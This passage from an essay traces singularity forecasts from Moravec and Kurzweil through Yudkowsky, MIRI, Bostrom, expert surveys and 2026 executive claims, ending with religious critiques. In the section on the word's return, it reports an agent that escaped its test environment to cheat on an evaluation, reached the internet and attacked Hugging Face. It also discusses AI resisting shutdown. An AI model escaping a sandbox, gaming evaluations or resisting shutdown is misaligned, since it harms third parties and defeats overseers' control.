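Each of them was partly right. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, needs about 1.4 billion operations to recognise what is in a picture. A computer doing a million operations a second could finish that in under half an hour if it had enough memory. But AlexNet had to be produced by training, which took nearly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations and would have taken the same computer about 15,000 years.

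### From the retina to a date

Moravec later based his estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it fairly well. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, concluded that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s. His calculation had three steps:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
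2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The third step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its volume as the retina. Moravec used the number of nerve cells in *Mind Children* (1988), then switched to volume because brain cells tend to be larger than retinal cells. His 1998 figures give the brain 1,000 times as many cells as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so choosing volume over cell count can change the answer a hundredfold.

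Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. He rated Deep Blue, which had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997, at one-thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured the fraction Kasparov could apply, so the comparison does little to support the estimate.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, tells frankly how his forecasts changed.

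| When he made the forecast | Operations per second for a brain | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, with an effort like the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

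The first two forecasts failed because nobody paid for the project. After that he waited for ordinary computers to become cheap enough. Between the last two forecasts his target rose tenfold, but the date hardly moved, because prices had fallen faster than he expected. Even a tenfold error about the brain shifts a forecast of this kind by only 3.3 doublings, or three to seven years.

A mistake about whether computing power is what matters would be far more serious. Robin Hanson and Hans Moravec argued about this in an online discussion of the paper (Hanson and Moravec 1998). Hanson asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available. If it depends on the typical researcher's, he suggested, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest could greatly speed up progress.

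AI companies later did something like the first half of that. Moravec had thought it unlikely, since nobody would devote a $20 million machine to imitating one person when there were millions of people to hire. But in the same paper, he expected factories to train robots on huge computers and then copy the results into any number of cheap ones. This answers his objection, because spending a fortune to train one mind makes sense when millions of customers use copies of it.

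According to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), Moravec thinks his forecast is more or less on track. He seems to be right about hardware. A graphics card that Nvidia launched at $999 in 2025 does about 5.6 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations a second, over half the speed he called for by about 2030.

Moravec was wrong about how machines would become intelligent. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026) reports that he expected programmers to write a separate module for each ability, and did not foresee neural networks that acquire their abilities from data. He also expected robots to gain abilities in the same order that animals had. In *The Universal Robot*, a NASA paper from the early 1990s, he thought a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade would make possible machines with the senses and movements of reptiles. Instead, AI learned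 to write essays and prove theorems while robots were still clumsy. This fits his observation that seeing and moving are harder for machines than reasoning, but contradicts his view that machines had to master seeing and moving first.

### Robots as children

*Mind Children* ends with machines replacing people. Moravec expected AI to improve itself once it reached the human level, take over the economy and spread into space. People would live well off AI's work for a time and then quietly disappear, like elderly parents. Some might upload their minds into computers. In *Robot* (1998), he imagined the whole universe eventually turning into computation.

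The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky took a similar view in "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", a 1994 essay in *Scientific American*. He answered yes, but said the robots would be our children. Most of the essay is about replacing worn-out parts of the brain. Minsky cited experiments by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who found that people store only about two bits of new information per second. At that rate, a person learning for twelve hours a day would store about three billion bits in a hundred years, which would fit on a compact disc.

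Moravec's figure for memory was 250,000 times larger than Minsky's, because he counted connections between nerve cells and gave each one byte. Minsky's number covers what people can show they remember in a test, and probably leaves out most of what they know about how to walk or recognise a voice.

Both arguments rely heavily on the comparison with children. Parents accept that their children will replace them partly because children inherit so much from them, including the capacity to love and to be bored, but machines might inherit none of it. Moravec conceded to his visitor in 2026 that the relationship between people and machines could end in conflict. He also said that people cannot fully control neural networks, since they do not write the code for what the networks learn, but he seemed calm about this.

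### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines and music synthesisers, began studying trends to time his product launches. He made his first forecasts in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and named his law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) sets out the argument in full and credits von Neumann, Good and Vinge with the idea of the singularity, so he knew their work by then. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) also uses Moravec's retina calculation.

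Kurzweil starts from the claim that evolution uses the products of one stage to make the next. DNA made more complicated animals possible, and computers help engineers design better computers. Progress therefore speeds up. When a technology becomes profitable, people also invest more in it, which increases the rate of growth too.

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology can improve forever. Each follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, which levels off when the method reaches its limits, and another method then replaces it. He plotted 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century and found five such methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. Across all five, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

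His mathematical model is short. Computing power V is proportional to knowledge W about how to build computers, and knowledge grows at a speed proportional to V. This gives

dW/dt = kW

with k a constant, and so ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, at rate b:

dW/dt = k eᵇᵗ W, so that W = W₀ exp((k/b)(eᵇᵗ − 1))

Here W₀ is the knowledge at the start. The exponent grows exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. (The solution printed in his essay amounts to a constant raised to the power t², which grows more slowly. The curve he fits to the data is a double exponential, so the error doesn't affect his dates.) Both formulas stay finite at every date, unlike the hyperbolic curves of von Foerster and Solomonoff.

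Kurzweil applies the same reasoning to technical progress as a whole, whose rate he thinks doubles every decade. The first decade of the twenty-first century would then bring 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, the next 40, and the last 10,240. These add up to 20,460, which seems to be the source of his famous "20,000 years of progress" in the century. But nobody can count years of progress the way engineers count calculations per second, so the doubling of progress in general is closer to an impression than a measurement.

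### Six epochs, 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's 2005 book divides his cosmic history, which resembles Teilhard's, into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of human and machine intelligence, and a final epoch in which "the universe wakes up".

Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a computer from a person by conversation. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a brain by about 2020, and scientists to have working models of the brain's regions by the mid-2020s. That left a few years to combine the hardware and the models. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a more recent version of his prediction, that AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029.

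Kurzweil based the 2045 date on how much computing power people would buy. He assumed that a brain does 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion people do 10²⁶, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much by the mid-2040s. If people spend a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's purchases will then add a billion times the thinking power of all humanity, which he called the singularity. The choice of a billion is arbitrary. A threshold of a million would put the date about ten doublings of computing power earlier, and Kurzweil himself says the curve has no break.

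Kurzweil defines the singularity as change so fast that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but he thinks people can still reason about life afterward, partly because they will become more intelligent as they merge with machines. In his account, tiny robots in the bloodstream will connect brains to computers, and the nonbiological part of each person's mind will grow until it does nearly all the thinking. This is his main difference from Moravec, who expected people to retire and watch.

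### Joy's alarm

Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and read part of his next book before it came out. In April 2000 Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He thought Kurzweil and Moravec were probably right about what was possible, and the prospect horrified him. He argued that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but a small group could one day make a dangerous virus or molecular machine that could copy itself. He wanted people to give up research in the most dangerous areas.

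Kurzweil disagreed with Joy about giving up research, because he thought bans would drive it underground and hold back the defences. But he defended Joy against people who called the dangers far-fetched. At one event a Nobel prizewinner said self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that this was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that progress was accelerating, so the same amount would take only 25 years.

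Those 25 years ended in 2026, and nobody has built such a machine. Joy's worry about biology, which never depended on Kurzweil's law, looks more realistic than his worry about nanotechnology.

### Curves that bend

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, objected that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that real growth is logistic. He also pointed out that an exponential has no "knee", the place where Kurzweil says the curve suddenly turns upward. An exponential has the same shape everywhere, so any apparent knee depends on the scale of the graph. A logistic curve does bend, and Modis estimated that a quantity at its apparent knee has only about a hundredfold growth left.

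Kurzweil replies that computing advances through a chain of S-curves, with each new method taking over as progress in the last one flattens. He also calculates that the physical limits of computing are too far away to matter before the singularity. This is a good answer to anyone who expects computing to stop improving when Moore's law ends. But the argument assumes that a new method will be available every time, and four successful changes are a small sample to base that on.

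Since 2001, computing power per dollar has kept growing exponentially, as Kurzweil predicted and many engineers doubted, but the growth has slowed, while his law said it would keep speeding up. His formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations a second for $1,000 in 2000. Nvidia's $999 card does some 22,000 times as many, which means a doubling about every 21 months, or about every 15 months using Nvidia's figure of 1.8 × 10¹⁵ for very low-precision arithmetic. By now, Kurzweil's curve requires a doubling in under a year. His sixth method, three-dimensional circuits perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, has not replaced flat silicon processors either. The computing power used to train AI grew faster than computing power per dollar, mainly because companies bought far more chips, and increased spending was also part of Kurzweil's argument.

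The economist John Quiggin raised a different problem in his 2005 review of the book. Quiggin (2026) reposted the review in October, in *The Singularity has been postponed*, and said in a new introduction that it had anticipated most of today's debate about AI and growth. He points readers to the part on Moore's law and the elasticity of demand, meaning how much more people buy when the price falls. If computing is 3% of the economy and people buy twice as much whenever its price halves, its share stays at 3% however often its quantity doubles, and growth runs into the limit that William Nordhaus tested for.

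That means Kurzweil's chart doesn't imply a singularity unless people respond to lower prices by spending more, as they have in the AI boom. Quiggin's subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, as something always 20 years away. This is less convincing, because Kurzweil has kept the same date since 1999 and it is now about three years away.

### Milestones that always point to now

Kurzweil's most famous chart plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis shows the time before the present and the other shows the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall near a straight line, with the time between events getting shorter toward the present.

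Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, showed in 2006 that such a chart points to "now" whenever someone draws it. Suppose a historian lists events 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years before the time of writing. The gaps between them halve from 500 years to 250 to 125, and seem about to vanish. People in any century list more events from the recent past than from the distant past, so a historian working in 1900 would get a line that ended in 1900.

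In 2005 Kurzweil had plotted 15 lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, to head off the charge that he picked the events himself. The lists showed much the same trend. In 2009 the biologist P. Z. Myers still accused him of choosing and combining events to fit the line. The 15 lists do answer the complaint that Kurzweil invented the pattern, but not Kelly's objection, because they all come from people living at about the same time, who share the same view of the past. A better test would compare lists from different centuries to see whether the end date moves.

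Modis had a particular reason to be annoyed, since he had collected most of these lists for a 2002 paper. He fitted both kinds of curve and preferred the logistic, on which change had already reached its fastest rate. Kurzweil used the data to support the opposite conclusion. But Modis also inferred from his curve that the universe is about halfway through its life. A method that draws such a conclusion from a list of events is probably too unreliable to settle what will happen to technology.

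Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised a debate at Stanford in 2000 with Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy. In 2007 he complained that Kurzweil and Moravec mixed sound ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that it was hard to tell them apart. By 2023 language models, rather than the charts, had changed his mind. He said that AI might soon leave humanity far behind, and that this had overturned some of his deepest beliefs.

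### The forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil has made so many forecasts for specific years that his record can look good or bad depending on which ones are chosen. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his forecasts for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers who checked his forecasts for 2019, in a project run by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, judged more than half of them false.

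| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer beats the world chess champion by 1998 (1990) | Deep Blue did so in 1997 |
| Glasses and contact lenses write displays onto our retinas by 2009 (about 2000) | People used laptops and phones |
| Life expectancy passes 100 by 2019 (1999) | It was about 79 in the United States |
| Supercomputers match his figure for a brain, 2 × 10¹⁶, by 2010 (2001) | They did so in about 2013 |
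| Computers can read on their own in the 2010s (2001) | Language models could do this fairly well by the end of the decade |
| $1,000 buys 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in about 2023 (2001) | In 2025 it bought less than a tenth of that, even at the lowest precision |

Kurzweil made the second forecast in *Accelerating Intelligence*, where he also expected fast wireless internet everywhere by 2009. The wireless forecast was too early, but much closer to being right. His predictions about computing have generally been good, but those about the human body have been poor, probably because biology and clinical trials limit the pace of medicine, however fast the chips are.

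Kurzweil's best forecast may be his 2001 suggestion that neural networks could learn to read, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. At the time, he thought the most promising way to get the software for intelligence was to scan a brain and copy its design. Developers built today's language models roughly as he had suggested, without a map of the brain.

Kurzweil's date of 2029, which most experts thought absurd in 1999, now looks quite reasonable. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on a much harder version of this test, with two-hour interviews. AI that can do everything a person can do is an even higher standard. The best systems now outdo nearly everyone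 at mathematics, but OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours this autumn, and robots lag well behind.

The merger of humans and computers is much further behind. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both of his dates and predicted that robots would connect our brains to computers in the 2030s. So far, brain implants have let a small number of patients move a cursor or speak through a machine. Kurzweil had reassured people who feared superhuman intelligence by saying that it would still be us. If AI advances on his schedule but the implants do not, the first superhuman minds will be separate from ours, as Moravec expected.

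## From the Singularity Institute to the AI companies, since 2000

Ray Kurzweil calculated a date for the singularity, but Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to bring the date forward. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he was 17 when he wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity", on 18 November 1996. The essay describes AIs that do research and double their own speed at ever shorter intervals until it becomes infinite. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reproduces a version in which Yudkowsky calculated that computers would match the processing power of the human brain in 2021. Their speed would then become infinite four years later, in 2025, though he wrote that "personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

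Yudkowsky had already tried the argument on the extropians' mailing list, where Robin Hanson objected on 17 November that computer power is not the same as smartness. In September 1998 Yudkowsky conceded that the shrinking intervals did "not describe a plausible situation", since nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever. He wrote that he had meant them only to illustrate positive feedback. People who quote the passage as a case for the singularity are therefore using a scenario that Yudkowsky himself had rejected within two years.

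He was just as confident about the conclusion. In the same message he said that with a computer as powerful as a brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could probably create a superhuman intelligence within five years. The singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

### A plan for 2010

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005, for creating a superhuman mind. These dates were targets rather than forecasts. He feared that a war fought with molecular machines would wipe out humanity, and he wanted the mind to exist in time to prevent it. Programmers would write a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person, that would redesign itself until it was superhuman. He hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would pay for most of this. He wrote that if governments tried to regulate AI, his group should resist or evade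 the rules, and that the project might have to move to Australia or China.

Yudkowsky's plan to start an AI industry with tools for programmers looks very good today. He thought an AI would be naturally suited to working with source code, and that cheaper software would attract investment. AI companies now earn a lot of money from coding tools and use them in their own research. But they made their AIs roughly by combining a few simple principles with a lot of hardware, which Yudkowsky had said would not be enough.

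In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Accounts of its original purpose differ. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that its founders had wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that a mind more intelligent than ours would also be more moral. Open Philanthropy, a funder, quotes a milder mission of helping humanity prepare for the moment when machines overtake it. The tax filings that Timelines cites give the purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI.

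### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky's description of his younger self in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) helps reconcile these accounts. He had accepted that builders should give some thought to making an AI friendly, but had never really believed that they could fail. He had thought that if humanity survived long enough, the singularity would happen and would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". In late 2002 he reconsidered what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done, and concluded that they would have been deadly. He decided to stop until he knew how to build AI safely. On his website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

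He still expected an intelligence explosion, but he no longer assumed that intelligence brings goodness with it, and this made the explosion frightening. He argued that a mind able to rewrite itself precisely would tend to keep the goals it started with. The goals of the first such mind might therefore determine the future of everything that came from Earth, whether or not anyone had chosen them well.

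Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on the 2008 post. He thought making an AI provably friendly would take longer than making a powerful one, so anyone who insisted on safety first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Legg was right about the race, since companies have built very capable systems while the safety problem remains unsolved. But the reply still holds if the first really dangerous system can't be corrected afterward.

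MIRI has since become much more pessimistic. On its current website, MIRI describes human extinction as the default outcome and wants AI development to stop until researchers have solved the problem. MIRI initially planned how to evade regulation, but it now asks governments for an international ban.

Because intelligence doesn't guarantee morality, superhuman AI might be bad. The claim that it will be bad by default also requires that most of the goals an AI might end up with would be deadly, and that developers can't reliably give it one of the others. In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky compared builders who hoped for the best to people who ask how anyone can be sure they won't win the lottery. That comparison fits an AI whose goals are more or less random. Developers now train their systems on human writing and reward them for helpful behaviour, so the systems' goals are not random, although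 nobody knows how well this training will control a system more capable than its trainers.

### The Summits and the money for DeepMind

Yudkowsky's hope for a Silicon Valley millionaire came true in December 2005, when Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match donations to the institute up to $100,000. The following May, the institute and Kurzweil held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. There were seven annual summits, the last in October 2012. Fox (2013), in *The Singularity Wars*, calls them the institute's main form of publicity. Well-known speakers lent the institute respectability, though most talked about their own interests rather than an intelligence explosion.

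The most consequential talk was probably Demis Hassabis's, in August 2010. DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis* lists it as "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Hassabis told the audience that brains learn general principles by replaying experiences during sleep, and that AI researchers should build something similar. His first slide carried the logo of a company nobody had mentioned in public before. According to *DeepMind and Google*, he had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Thiel, who funded the conference.

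Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) describes how Hassabis caught Peter Thiel's attention at a party at Thiel's house by talking about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, two chess pieces of equal value. Thiel made the first major investment in DeepMind, and Google bought the company in 2014.

The Summit helped to start one of the world's leading AI companies, mainly by giving Hassabis a chance to meet a wealthy investor. His ideas about learning came from neuroscience, and his choice of venue doesn't show that he got his ambitions from Yudkowsky or Kurzweil.

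The institute was also linked to Anthropic through Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped match donations to the institute in the winter of 2010–11. In 2011 Tallinn discussed its work at length with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Timelines records that Dario Amodei joined the first call. Karnofsky was not persuaded at the time, and in 2012 he explained publicly why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. In 2021 Tallinn led the first large round of investment in Anthropic, which Amodei was then running.

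### Two organisations with one word

In 2008 Kurzweil and others founded Singularity University, which taught people about new technologies and how to use them for good causes. It had little in common with the Singularity Institute apart from the name. Kurzweil was also listed on the institute's board in those years, but a reply to Fox's post, based on the minutes, suggests that he didn't know it for most of that time.

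Fox reports that Yudkowsky called the university's work "technoyay". The university dealt with the next generation of gadgets, not the end of human life as we know it, so it had moved away from Kurzweil's theory too. Its graduates would say they had been "at Singularity last week", as one might say "at Harvard". Fox concluded it was time to stop using the word "singularity".

In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit from the institute, which agreed to change its name to avoid confusion and did so within weeks. MIRI (2013) also gave a reason unrelated to the sale. The institute was giving up public outreach to work on mathematics, so it needed to hire researchers, and its market research had found that they could feel awkward about working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan".

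MIRI kept its theory when it changed its name. On 1 February 2013, two days after the announcement, it published its director's book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. Kurzweil kept using the word "singularity". In December 2012 he joined Google as a director of engineering to work on getting computers to understand language. Fisher and Severini give his more recent title there as "AI Visionary".

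### Bostrom does without the word

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a far larger audience. Bostrom had debated the singularity with Vernor Vinge in 1998, but in the book's first chapter he explained that he would avoid the term because people used it in too many senses and it had become associated with techno-utopian prophecy. He wrote about an "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" instead.

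Bostrom kept the mathematics, however. He wrote the speed of an intelligence explosion as

dI/dt = O/R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the quality-weighted effort going into improving it, and R, which he called recalcitrance, is how strongly it resists improvement. Suppose that the system does most of the work on itself, so that O grows in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R halves whenever I doubles, dI/dt is proportional to I², as in Heinz von Foerster's doomsday equation. If R rises faster than I, progress slows down. The formula doesn't say which case is true, but it does show what the disagreement is about.

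He also stated Yudkowsky's 2002 discovery more carefully. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He added that machines with very different goals would have some of the same reasons to act, since staying switched on and acquiring resources are useful for nearly any goal. A machine could therefore be dangerous to people without any ill will toward them.

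Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Thiel all endorsed the book, which had deliberately dropped the word "singularity". Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI the year after it came out. The book is one of the best-documented links between the singularity literature and the AI companies.

### What the expert surveys carried with them

Bostrom concluded that human-level machine intelligence was fairly likely by the middle of the century. He cited surveys of experts that he had carried out with the philosopher Vincent Müller, rather than relying on Kurzweil's curves.

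Fisher and Severini argue that this hid the old assumptions instead of removing them. On their account, Bostrom openly rejected Kurzweil's ideas but brought them back as a statistic that looked scientific. Belief in a singularity was common among people who worked on AGI at the time, so their answers probably reflected it. Only 31% of the people invited replied, and about 68% of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that the pollsters had organised.

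If most of the experts had taken their dates from the same few books, their 170 answers would be much weaker evidence than 170 independent judgments, though that wouldn't make the dates wrong.

The survey allows a partial test, because Müller and Bostrom also questioned the 100 most cited authors in AI, whom they did not recruit through their conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues later surveyed thousands of people who had published at the main machine-learning conferences.

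| Survey | Replies | Median date for an even chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, everyone | 170 | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors only | 29 | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The conference-goers do seem to have made the group's estimated date for human-level AI about ten years earlier. They had a bigger effect on the estimated chance that superintelligence would soon follow, which matters more for an intelligence explosion. The whole group gave a 75% chance that it would follow within 30 years, but the most cited authors gave only 50%, as did the machine-learning researchers of 2016. Fisher and Severini's suspicion is therefore partly right, especially about what happens after human-level AI.

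Even so, "by the middle of the century" roughly holds if the conference-goers are excluded. The date from the 2016 survey is later, but Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, whereas Müller and Bostrom had asked only when machines would do most professions as well as a typical worker. Response rates fell to about 15% by 2023, so low response is a weakness of the later surveys too.

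Two results from the 2023 survey also fit badly with the idea that the experts were repeating singularitarian predictions. Just after ChatGPT came out, their median date was 12 years closer than in the previous survey, which suggests that they were reacting to what they had seen machines do. When asked about automating every occupation rather than every task, they gave a median answer of 2116, almost 70 years later. Anyone reading dates off Kurzweil's graph would have given similar answers to both questions. This inconsistency is a problem for Bostrom too, because it means that the experts had no settled view for a survey to measure.

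Fisher and Severini could reply that these assumptions are now so widespread that they affect every survey of AI researchers. They may be right, but then a survey can't confirm it. It would be more useful to ask researchers for their reasons as well as their dates.

### The word returns

For about ten years after the institute changed its name, leaders of AI companies mostly talked about AGI or superintelligence. Altman brought back the word "singularity" in June 2025 with *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

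Altman mostly makes the claim about accelerating change, describing progress as a smooth exponential curve that looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back. He also makes a cautious version of the claim about an intelligence explosion. He reports that scientists say AI has made them two or three times as productive, and suggests that faster AI research might be its most important use. He calls this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but says it differs from an AI rewriting its own code without help. Fortune (2025) omitted this distinction when it reported that humanity had passed the point "at which AI begins to improve itself".

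Altman does not claim a prediction horizon, despite his opening line. He forecasts AI systems that find new insights in 2026 and useful robots in 2027, and he expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. The comparison with a black hole fits his account in one way, since nobody would notice crossing the event horizon. But the event horizon is also the point of no return, and he gives no reason why people could not still slow down.

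In 2026 several other executives said that the singularity had begun or was close.

| Speaker | Date | Words | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe | February | "the first quarter of the Singularity" | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | July | "We are in the Singularity" | Not stated |
| Sam Altman | July | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Not stated |
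| Stripe, to its shareholders | By August | It began on 1 January | Accelerating change, in the economy |
| Demis Hassabis | By summer | "foothills" | That the steep part is still ahead |

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that a post about recent advances, to which Musk was replying, prompted the July remarks. The advances included an incident from the week before. To cheat on an evaluation, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

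In a letter quoted in Gizmodo's *What If This Was How You Found Out The Singularity Has Begun?*, Stripe admitted that the term was "fuzzy" and cited a large increase in the number of new companies as its own reason. Stripe also said that it was trying to imagine a quadrillion-dollar world economy. The world now produces roughly $120 trillion a year, and at ordinary growth of 3% it would reach a quadrillion in about 70 years, so the figure would suggest a singularity only if it came much sooner. A count of new companies is poor evidence of that, because AI may have made companies easier to start without making them produce more.

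Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more definite claim without using the word "singularity". He wrote in October 2025 that AI was not yet improving itself but was improving parts of the next AI with growing independence. His claim is about the intelligence explosion, and unlike the other claims, it can be checked against measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

### The critics

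The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions and argued that none had been met. People have not merged with machines, which Kurzweil expects them to do, and we can still see some way into the future. Technology has not escaped human control, because people could switch it off, though they mostly choose not to, out of greed. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to surpass everyone at everything, but Marcus thought that current AI could do at most two of ten expert-level tasks he had listed for a bet.

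He is right that no machine yet meets Good's definition. His count of two looks uncertain, though, because the best systems have become so strong at mathematics. His point about switching off is also weaker than he suggests, because being physically able to stop machines helps little if nobody ever does. Samuel Butler and Vinge both argued that people would keep machines running because they depended on them or feared their rivals, and greed has the same effect.

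Marcus also noted that some companies that had cut staff because of AI were hiring again. This is evidence against the claim that AI can already replace most workers, but only weak evidence about how fast AI is improving.

Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the attack on Hugging Face did not count because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. He would expect a singularity to involve AI that chose its own goals and could sustain itself. But none of the three claims requires AI to do either. Good hoped his machine would be docile, and an obedient AI could still set off an intelligence explosion if its owners told it to design a better AI.

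Gizmodo observed that the people announcing the singularity either have money at stake in it or move that money around. This is a good reason to ask them for evidence, and they have offered very little apart from Stripe's remark about new companies.

### What a gradual singularity changes

Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's slow transformation with Kurzweil's "unmistakable break". Kurzweil's curve has no break either, but he tied the singularity to a level of computing power that the world either will or won't reach in the 2040s. Altman sets no such level, so someone who says "we are in it" because progress follows an exponential curve could have said the same in 1990, and nothing that happens next year could prove the claim wrong.

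According to Gizmodo, an early agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as achieved when a system could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That threshold doesn't directly measure a system's abilities, since a company can reach it by selling a mediocre product to a great many customers.

The gradual meaning also makes it harder to talk about stopping. People can still decide to delay or prevent a singularity that lies ahead, but one that has already started sounds beyond anyone's control. Fisher and Severini warn that if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Altman leaves room for choice, since he wants a public discussion about the limits on what AI may do, but he wants the companies to continue their work in the meantime.

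He is confident because he believes society is resilient and will learn from its mistakes. That is a sensible policy if AI improves slowly enough for people to notice and fix each problem. It worked in July, when OpenAI was able to shut down the models that had attacked Hugging Face. MIRI fears that it will keep working only until the first system that nobody can shut down. The steady progress Altman describes doesn't resolve that concern, because capabilities can rise steadily until shutting a system down is no longer possible.

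## Whether the singularity is a religion or an ideology in technical form

Marcus and Gizmodo doubted that the singularity had begun. Other critics criticize the idea for its origins. Some see it as the Christian hope for the end of the world, restated in technical language, and others trace it to eugenics. The connections are real, but a belief with a strange or shameful history can still be true.

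### Eternal life by other means

The British philosopher John Gray made the religious argument in his 2011 book *The Immortalization Commission*. Theos' *The Immortalization Commission by John Gray* (2011) summarizes it as the claim that people want to live forever and will turn to science if religion can't offer a credible way. Half of the book is about Victorian and Edwardian intellectuals who looked for proof of life after death in the "automatic writing" of mediums. Gray also discusses Bolsheviks who expected science to conquer death. In an interview for The Daily Beast's *Human Quest for Immortality* (2011), he called Kurzweil's ideas "essentially a resurfacing of this dream".

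Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) and an article the same year. The article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compares the ideas of Moravec and Kurzweil with those in ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. The ancient writers felt trapped in an evil world. They expected God to make a new one soon and give good people glorious, immortal bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that our bodies make us learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. They expect to escape these limits soon by moving human minds into machines. Moravec also thought future minds might simulate dead people accurately enough to bring them back.

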